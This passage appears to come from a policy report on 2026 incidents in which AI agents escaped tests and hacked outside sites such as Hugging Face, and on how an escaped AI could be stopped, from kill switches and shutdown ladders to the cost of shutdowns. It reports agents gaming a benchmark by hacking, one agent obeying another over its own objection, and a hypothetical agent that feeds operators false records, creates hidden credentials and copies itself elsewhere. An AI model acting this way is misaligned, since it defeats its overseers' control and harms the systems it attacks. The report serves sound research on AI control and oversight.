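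| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the public learned who was responsible | Delay from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | 11 days |
| OpenAI and the Australian portal | 18 June | Unclear | 24 September | 14 weeks |
| Google and three companies | May | Unclear | 18 September | About 4 months |
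| Anthropic and three organisations | Unclear | During a review of past tests | 30 July | Unclear |
| Meta and one company | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear |

Outsiders often sped up disclosure. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, and that case had the shortest known delay before disclosure. Google came forward after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Australian breach, which suggests that his government had not found it on its own. On the day OpenAI disclosed the contacts with American websites, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. Anthropic and Meta seem to have come forward on their own, but only after OpenAI's admission had put every developer under suspicion.

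The incidents were also less independent than they appear in the list. Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models broke out, and its spokesperson traced Meta's case to a problem that Anthropic had reported a week earlier. This gives less reason to hope that many small warnings would provide many separate chances to respond effectively.

### Who accepted a cost?

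OpenAI made the clearest sacrifices. Immediately after the incident, it stopped using its most capable models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually let the work resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also expanded its automated monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

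The break-in was one of two reasons. The other was that OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might be capable of cyberattacks at the level labelled "Critical" in its voluntary safety rules. In those rules, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2026) had pointed out in July. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) and other reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

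The August pause was therefore a small test of Mengesha's proposal that companies should state in advance what would make them act. The promise seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI had never paused development on safety grounds before. But OpenAI decided for itself whether it had reached the threshold, continued smaller training runs, and announced that it was rewriting the rules. Astra was on sale by 11 September. Demand was so high that OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it lacked computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

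The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September the company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Scher and colleagues estimated that America had a six-month lead over China. If OpenAI had stopped all its work while its rivals continued theirs, the pauses would have used up about a seventh of that lead. They used up less because much of OpenAI's work continued.

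Anthropic, its closest rival, did not join the August pause. It had just published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said that Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company but the two had now swapped roles, and that neither was stopping. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown the same month but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Ortutay's timeline records no pause by Google or Meta.

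OpenAI paused first without any guarantee that others would follow, and its main rival later moved in the same direction. One player in a stag hunt might draw in another this way. But each company also had its own reasons. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if it had not paused. An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in September. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers had also signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026).

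OpenAI also did little to reassure its rivals while it was pausing. It used the past tense when it revealed the two-week pause in August, and it announced the September pause six days after starting it, so rivals couldn't respond to either pause when it began.

### What governments agreed, and what they built

Two days after OpenAI's admission, the White House was monitoring the incident, which did not commit it to any action (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Federal officials were reviewing new models under a voluntary process whose details they had not published. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but that was before any developer had admitted to a break-in.

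The main international result came from a meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in Washington in September. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese officials had discussed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. On 25 September the White House announced a regular US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The announcement came about nine weeks after OpenAI's admission, whereas governments took five months to adopt the conventions after Chernobyl.

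The agreement was much weaker than those conventions, though. One of them made reporting a legal duty, whereas the White House announced a channel without defining what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what either side would have to tell the other. The two governments also used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council's version, which still called it AI.

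Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete.

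In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

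Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This went further than President Biden and Xi's statement two years earlier, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But it would not have prevented any of the 2026 break-ins, because no army was involved. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

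Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Of the two governments' AI measures that month, the most specific was therefore a competitive one. The incident channel could still be useful. Hotlines cost little, and officials may have a private procedure even though none has been published. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) stress in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, and the leaders planned to meet again in December.

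### Did the public change its mind?

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 50% in June 2025. So concern rose sharply when people encountered a new product, without any disaster, and then barely changed for two years.

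In October 2026, after the break-ins, AP-NORC reported that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Comparing this result with Pew's figures wouldn't measure a change in opinion, because a person may be excited about AI in daily life and still want companies to slow down. ABC News wrote in late September that concern about catastrophic risk had been growing, but it pointed to the protest resignation at Anthropic and to another Anthropic researcher's warning of a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The break-ins may have mattered mostly because they made warnings like that one more believable. Isolating their effect would require a poll that asked similar samples the same question shortly before and after 21 July.

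It is also unclear how much a change in public opinion would have influenced governments. Pew's question measures how people feel about AI in general, not whether they would accept higher prices or give up a service to make AI safer.

### Ordinary security lapses or a deeper danger?

Some critics in the industry argued that the companies had simply been careless. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) urged readers to keep perspective while, as he put it, everyone in cybersecurity was losing their minds.

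Good evidence supports that view. Anthropic's and Meta's models had internet access because somebody had set up the tests wrongly. Google's model guessed one password and found others that were public. OpenAI ran its tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. When it repeated the tests with the instructions and software from its customer version, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that the monitoring it has since adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

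The opposing view is that a security lapse explains how the agents could break in, but not why they did. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found signs that training had rewarded cheating, which may have made the behaviour more likely. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the problems that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. Many agents carried on after they had the answer they needed, though this did not raise their scores. One agent objected in its written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent told it to. Some others refused to take part.

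OpenAI concluded that alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Anthropic judged its own cases similarly in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models had been wrongly told they were in a simulation, but they also discounted evidence that the computers they were attacking were real.

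The two views are compatible, and the facts support both, but they differ on what would fix the problem. If carelessness was the cause, better-isolated tests should nearly end it, but if the models' behaviour was the cause, isolation would only delay more incidents until a more capable model finds another way out or a developer makes another mistake. At the rate of Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 runs, a million runs would produce about 21. Better isolation should lower the rate, but developers are also running more tests with stronger models. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expected more such incidents and saw no clear plan for preventing them.

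No case showed an AI trying to gain lasting power. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is reassuring about the agent's motive, but less so about what a system might do if its goal required money or power.

### How far did the response get?

People did better at noticing the danger than at passing on what they had noticed, which are two of the five steps in any defence. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised behaviour in May and again in June, but they did not prevent the attack in July. Better sensors would have helped, but someone also needed to connect the signs and have the authority to stop a test. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

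In the main case, the attack was traced quickly because OpenAI had the agents' records on its own machines and was willing to search them. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. If an AI ran on machines its developer did not control, or if its developer chose to stay silent, investigators might know no more than Hugging Face did on 16 July.

The response varied with who had to decide. OpenAI began stopping its tests on the day it recognised the problem. Companies took weeks to decide what to do about training, and each decided separately. Governments had two months to agree on demanding measures and chose to hold talks. This is roughly what one would have expected from the history of nuclear accidents and epidemics, and it is fair to call it a failure only if one thinks the incidents justified a stronger response.

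OpenAI could carry out the shutdown easily because it owned or rented the machines, could stop the tests and could lock away the model responsible. It didn't need a rival, a foreign government or an electricity company to act, so the incident didn't test a weakest-link task. OpenAI has since prepared for a faster response. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and states that OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access.

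The evidence on keeping to a decision is more discouraging. Each pause ended within about two weeks, and OpenAI was selling Astra about a month after judging that it might be critically dangerous. OpenAI says it used the time to add safeguards, and a pause that ends once the safeguards are ready has served its purpose. But outsiders had no agreed standard for checking whether they were ready. In late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing frontier training. It described full safety cases, the rigorous kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal. By November OpenAI had introduced its own safety cases, though no law required its rivals to do the same.

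The mild response to these incidents should probably not change anyone's expectations about a real emergency very much, because the harm was so small. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that governments would or would not act decisively in a grave AI emergency. Suppose also that governments that would act decisively have an 80% chance of responding mildly to a minor incident, while those that would not have a 95% chance. On these invented numbers, a mild response should lower the person's confidence in decisive action only from 50% to about 46%.

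For the same reason, OpenAI's quick action in July is weak evidence for optimism. OpenAI lost some research time by stopping the tests, but no hospital or bank depended on them. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, and they were still running on machines that OpenAI could switch off.

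## What would it take to stop an escaped AI?

An AI is easiest to stop while it is still on its developer's machines, as in July. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who said a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thought doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible. An AI that has spread is harder to stop largely because other people own the computers it is running on, and they have to act too.

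### The developer's own switch

In early November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced the company's system of the same name, which stops jobs within 35 seconds. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. Whenever a job needs more output from a model, it must send a request, and software checks whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, and the software refuses the next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

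If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. Engineers call this failing closed. It should prevent an AI from keeping itself running by disabling the switch, but OpenAI loses research time whenever the system has a fault.

A shutdown switch can also fail to stop a run when it should, as happened in the 20 September incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

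The 35 seconds also start only when a person or program decides to stop the job. TechSpot reported in August that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. The half-hour for ruling out a false alarm begins only after that alert, so a job could run for an hour after the first sign of trouble without anyone breaking the rules. Warnings were missed for weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay.

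Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to the rest. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it offers to customers. Neither would affect a copy of a model on somebody else's computer.

### Six rungs

In a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI as a ladder. Cutting the power is the last rung because it is the least precise and the most expensive.

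| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Cut its network access and cancel its credentials | The developer and the cloud company | It holds accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
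| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compel others to cut the facility's network connections | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre's operator | Many private parties must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses machines outside the United States |

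Colgan and colleagues already see signs of trouble on the first two rungs. Agents in tests may be able to avoid monitoring, and some have obtained and used accounts that their operators didn't know about.

While an AI is confined to one building, the rungs back one another up, and only one of them has to work. If each of the six had an independent 50% chance of working, at least one would work about 98% of the time (1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup>). This reasoning may be roughly right for a clumsy system that is not trying to resist, and it is a good reason to have many mediocre safeguards.

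The 98% estimate is much too optimistic for an AI that is trying to resist. Colgan and colleagues list four ways the upper rungs can all fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to. The AI may have turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable AI could bring about any of these by persuading, deceiving or threatening the people in charge, or by feeding them false reports. All four together would be "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange". If one deception could defeat all six rungs and had an even chance of succeeding, the 98% would fall to 50%.

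### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the rungs might fail. A medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it as an agent on leased capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It begins extracting payments it calls consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders can respond.

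The first rung fails because the agent gives the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The second fails because the agent has made itself new credentials under the firm's legitimate account, and nobody has a full list of them. The third fails because the original developer, though willing to help, has no control over the modified agent or the machines. Its licence covers only what the firm may build and sell.

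The remaining option is to cut the AI off at the data centre where it is running. The operator could switch the machines off, and most operators probably would if they believed an escaped AI was running on them. But they would have to take an outsider's word over that of a paying customer whose records look normal, and closing the whole facility would cut off every other tenant. If the operator refused, the authorities would have to go to court, or find every company that connects the building to the internet and compel it to disconnect the building. Cutting the building's power from the grid would be the last resort.

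The example requires only a business arrangement that already exists and an agent somewhat better at hacking than those of 2026, though not superhuman. Colgan and colleagues chose it because they think a power cut would be most useful in incidents of middling severity. Somebody higher on the ladder could deal with a milder incident, and officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

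The agent in the example also stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues say their analysis applies only to systems that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. That is more plausible for small models, or for agent software that calls a model running elsewhere, than for the largest models. Agent software that depends on a model elsewhere has not really escaped, because it stops working if the developer closes the account it is using. The agents that broke into Hugging Face depended in this way on models running at OpenAI. An AI is much harder to stop if it has obtained its own model file or is built on a model that anyone can download.

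### Why pulling the plug may not work

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an American order to cut the power could fail. These include difficulty finding the AI, backup power that could keep it running, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Locating the AI means tracing its activity to a particular building. Hugging Face could not even trace its intruder to a company. Even the right building may hold thousands of machines belonging to many customers.

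Data centres keep batteries and generators so that power cuts don't interrupt service to their customers. Colgan and colleagues note two recent events in which this backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes a substation fire in the summer of 2025 in Loudoun County, Virginia, the hub of the American data centre industry. The data centres supplied by that substation used backup power for several days.

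An operator who wanted to help could shut down the whole facility, so the authorities would turn to the grid only if the operator was unwilling, out of reach or compromised. In those cases, the generators would keep running. Cutting the grid connection could still help if the authorities also stopped fuel deliveries, but it would take days.

Legal action would be slow too. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the American grid make no provision for disconnecting an industrial site urgently, or for the possibility that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic option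 is to go to court, with the grid as a weak backstop at best.

A shutdown works only if people can detect the AI, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the AI sets itself up elsewhere. If the AI has its own one-terabyte model file and a connection that carries ten gigabits a second, it can copy the file in about 13 minutes, though finding suitable machines and starting the copy might take much longer. OpenAI's 35 seconds would be fast enough if somebody had noticed. A court that issued an order within a day, which would be very fast, would still take about a hundred times as long as the transfer.

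These findings describe the law as of October 2026. Legislators could change it, but the generators and the copying would still be obstacles. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

### Narrow cuts and broad ones

Refineries and chemical plants already have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what the equivalent for AI would be. It found no single switch, but many levels at which people can intervene, from the chips and buildings to the software and the networks through which an AI acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", whoever has technical control of the switch there, which may not be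 the company that owns the AI.

Each level also offers narrow and broad options. A network owner can block a single address or disconnect a great many, and a data centre owner can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Broader cuts are more disruptive to people who have nothing to do with the AI, but narrower ones require knowing much more precisely where it is.

Suppose investigators are certain that an AI is somewhere in a building, and 90% sure that it is only on ten particular machines. Switching off those ten leaves a 10% chance that it survives. Closing the whole building removes that chance, so it is worth doing if the harm from a surviving AI would be more than ten times the extra disruption. If the investigators were only 50% sure about the ten machines, the harm would need to be only more than twice the extra disruption. The less they know about where the AI is, the stronger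 the case for a broad shutdown, which is the kind the machines' owners will most resist. Good records of which model is running on which machine would make a shutdown less disruptive as well as faster.

The right switch also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block that person's access without affecting other users. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its company's knowledge may take a combination of broader measures and more coordination. Whoever issues the order has to know where the incident is coming from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Some of this can be worked out during the incident, but a list of owners and their emergency contacts has to be ready beforehand. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law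 School told Hall that companies without the right policies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall an off switch for data centre chips. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. The authorities could then stop every chip by withholding the message, without having to find the machines the AI was running on.

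The authorities could then make the broadest cut when they knew almost nothing, or a narrower one by withholding the message from a single region. But the scheme would not cover the millions of chips already in use unless owners could add it to them, and nearly every chipmaker would have to cooperate. If the message failed or an attacker blocked it, hospitals' computers could stop working even though no AI had escaped.

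### Why running a model takes so few machines

An AI can spread because it needs far less computing power to run than its developer needed to train it. A common rule of thumb is that, for every number a model contains, it takes about two calculations per token to run the model and about six to train it. Most of the difference arises because training covers trillions of tokens and the developer wants it finished within months.

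Training a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, at six calculations per parameter per token. An H100 chip might perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations per second, so the developer would need about 35,000 chips to finish in 100 days.

Running the finished model mainly requires enough memory to hold it. At one byte per number, the model takes up a terabyte, which fits on 16 H100s with room to spare. Training it took more than 2,000 times as many chips.

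The 35,000 chips would also be easier to detect than the 16. With their cooling, the 35,000 would draw about 50 megawatts, and the electricity company would certainly know about them. The 16 would draw around 20 kilowatts, about as much as 17 average American homes, which nobody would notice in a building full of other computers.

Controls designed to halt AI development would therefore be much less useful after an AI had escaped. Inspectors who can find every cluster of 35,000 chips may prevent anyone from training a new model, but they will not find the escaped AI's copies.

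A model of this size needs sixteen H100s, which are expensive, specialised equipment, so it could not run undetected on office laptops. Smaller models could, though they would usually be less capable. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from smaller models, so more machines will be able to run a dangerous one.

### Where one company's decision stops being enough

Before the third rung, the developer can end the incident alone. Once a copy is running elsewhere, shutting down the original does little, and the developer becomes one of many participants in the response.

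The backups that make the ladder look strong at a single site offer less protection when the AI is running at several, because it needs only one to survive. This makes stopping it a weakest-link problem. Suppose the six rungs give a 98.4% chance of stopping the AI at any one site. If success at each site is independent, the chance of stopping it at all of them is about 73% for 20 sites and about 21% for 100.

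The number of organisations involved also grows. Each site has an operator, at least one internet carrier and an electricity supplier, so 20 sites could involve 60 organisations in a dozen countries. The number might be smaller, because a few cloud companies own a large share of the machines. If most copies were running on those companies' machines, a few phone calls could be enough to get most of them removed.

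However, defenders can win gradually if they remove copies faster than the AI makes them. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, the number doubles every day, and defenders remove 90% of the total at the end of each day. There will be 200 copies after one day, 40 after two and, on average, fewer than one after five. If defenders can remove only 40% each day, the number grows by 20% a day instead. They have to remove more than 50% each day for the number to fall. Health authorities can end an epidemic in the same way, without finding every patient on the first day.

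This result changes if ten of the 1,000 copies are in a country whose government can't or won't help. Defenders might clear the rest of the world in five days, but by then the ten would have become 320, and after ten days there would be 10,240. At 16 chips each, those would need about 164,000 chips, so a small country would run out of machines first. But new copies would still spread from there, and other countries would have to keep looking for them indefinitely. They could cut the country's connections to the outside world, though that would again depend on every neighbour and carrier taking part.

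The few countries and companies that own most of the advanced chips could probably keep an escaped AI small if they cooperated. Getting rid of it altogether would take cooperation from every place that had enough machines to run it.

### Three last resorts

If the AI had already spread around the world, a powerful country might be tempted to act alone. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures with global reach that the United States might conceivably take by itself at short notice. He considered only an AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to people or to the continuity of the American government. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

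The most drastic measure would be to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy the machines the AI depends on. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer thinks this measure would be viable only if four assumptions all held.

1. The pulses would have to damage the right equipment. Ordinary building materials weaken them considerably, large computing facilities may have particularly good protection, and nobody can find out how well the measure would work without trying it.
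2. There would have to be enough weapons. A strong pulse covers perhaps 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations.
3. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. It would wreck the electricity and communications that people needed to go on fighting, while the AI might recover from backups or protected machines.
4. Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, although what they saw would look exactly like a first strike.

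He thinks it's extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a global attack. If the authorities knew where the AI was, they could use gentler methods, such as cutting power to a region.

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and to keep its copies from coordinating. But engineers designed the internet to survive the loss of its parts. It has more than 1,500 exchanges, where networks pass traffic to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks that physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible, and that even a partial attempt would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Halting traffic through the largest carriers would require control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States.

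He finds it more practical to shut down the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are American, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the directory exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI might manage without it.

Any of these shutdowns would also interrupt banking, traffic control, emergency services, military communications and the control of industrial plants. A shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

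The third measure would use specialised AI against the rogue one. One version would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This could be far more precise than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and would leave hospitals and banks running if it worked as intended. But nobody has built such a tool, and Vermeer calls the idea speculative. The tool might fail against a sophisticated opponent, and it might escape control, since the defenders would be releasing software that spreads by itself.

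Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing this situation matters most. His paper is a preliminary study of three options, chosen partly because one country might be able to carry them out. A coalition that had prepared in advance would have better options, including local power cuts in many places at once. But the paper is evidence against the hope that a single great power could stop an escaped AI on everyone's behalf. The United States could have paid for the whole smallpox campaign and still gained from it, but it could not solve this problem so easily by spending money, because other people own too many of the machines, cables and networks.

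## What would a shutdown cost, and who would resist it?

The owners of those machines, cables and networks would lose money by switching them off, and so would their customers. Their losses would depend on what stopped working.

| Action | What stops | Who loses at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Work on future models | The developer and its investors |
| Withdrawing one model | One product, while others keep running | People who preferred it, and firms whose software relies on it |
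| Stopping all AI services | Every model, including those inside other companies' products | Hundreds of millions of users, and the businesses and public services that rely on AI |

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. But nobody has tried to stop all AI services, so any estimate of the cost has to be based on cases where societies stopped other valuable things.

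### Four costly precautions

On 11 September 2001 American air traffic controllers cleared the country's airspace in about two and a half hours. Their command centre learned from television that an aircraft had struck the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, was on his first day in the job. Shortly after 9:42 a.m. he ordered all airborne aircraft to land at the nearest airport, according to Rutgers Law Review. All of the roughly 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) records that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m.

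The stop was also short. American airports handled 38,047 flights on 10 September, 252 on 12 September and 34,743 on 18 September, according to IATA's *9.11 Fact Sheet*. UNHCR notes that by the morning of 14 September regulators had cleared 421 of 451 airports to reopen under new security rules. Many small private aircraft had to wait weeks to fly again. An industry estimate in Smithsonian Magazine puts the losses of businesses at small airports at $400 million.

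*Financial Management* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, estimated that passenger airlines lost $988 million in the first four days after the September 11 attacks. It projected losses of $6.5 billion to $10.5 billion by the end of the year, mostly because passengers would stay away. The grounding itself therefore accounted for at most about 15% of the expected losses. Eleven days after the attacks, President Bush signed a law giving the airlines $5 billion in compensation.

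Governments moved more slowly against COVID-19 but demanded far more. China closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, for 76 days from 23 January 2020. Most other governments waited until March, and by early April about half the world's population had been ordered or advised to stay at home. The world economy shrank by about 3% that year, and IATA reports that airline passenger traffic fell by 66%.

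People complied with Covid lockdowns at first largely because they were frightened. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to compare neighbouring American areas with different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60%, but legal orders explained only 7 of those 60 percentage points. Compliance weakened over time. China kept using lockdowns for almost three years, until protests spread through its cities in November 2022. It abandoned them the next month.

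Japan's reactors stopped without a national order. The prime minister asked one company to close its Hamaoka plant in May 2011. The other reactors went offline one by one for routine inspections, and local leaders were then reluctant to let them restart. Within 14 months all were idle. Two ran again for about a year from July 2012, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) cites a government estimate that replacing the lost power cost 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of GDP. Electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region.

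Stopping the reactors probably killed people as well. Neidell and colleagues estimate that people heated their homes less, which caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population. For comparison, they cite a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 from radiation. They concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident, though the abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, leaves out that comparison. A hasty AI shutdown could kill people too, for instance if hospitals lost software their staff could no longer work without.

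The fourth precaution, fixing the Y2K bug, came before any disaster. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would read 2000 as 1900. American firms and public agencies spent about $100 billion on the problem from 1995 onwards, or $365 per resident, according to the US Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*. John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, put the worldwide total at $200 billion in Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999), while Slate cites estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion.

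No single authority ordered this work. Most firms did it because their own systems would otherwise fail on a date nobody could dispute, and regulators and the press watched the rest. Few serious failures followed in the new year, and people still disagree about why. Barton reported a market research company's claim that hype had wasted $70 billion. The head of New Zealand's readiness commission replied that the claim relied on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on technology.

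In each of these cases, most of those who complied were protecting themselves, whether by landing a plane, staying at home, keeping a town's reactor off or repairing a bank's computers. But a company that switches off its own AI gets little protection from an AI running elsewhere.

### Switching off a country's internet

A state can also impose a shutdown on people who don't want it. Iran blocked the internet on 8 January 2026 during mass protests, let connections return in February, and blocked them again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. The second blackout lasted 88 days. In *'Greetings after 88 days'* (Elwelly, Giles and McConaghy, 2026), one programmer said that people who ran businesses through Instagram and Telegram had "lost everything during this blackout".

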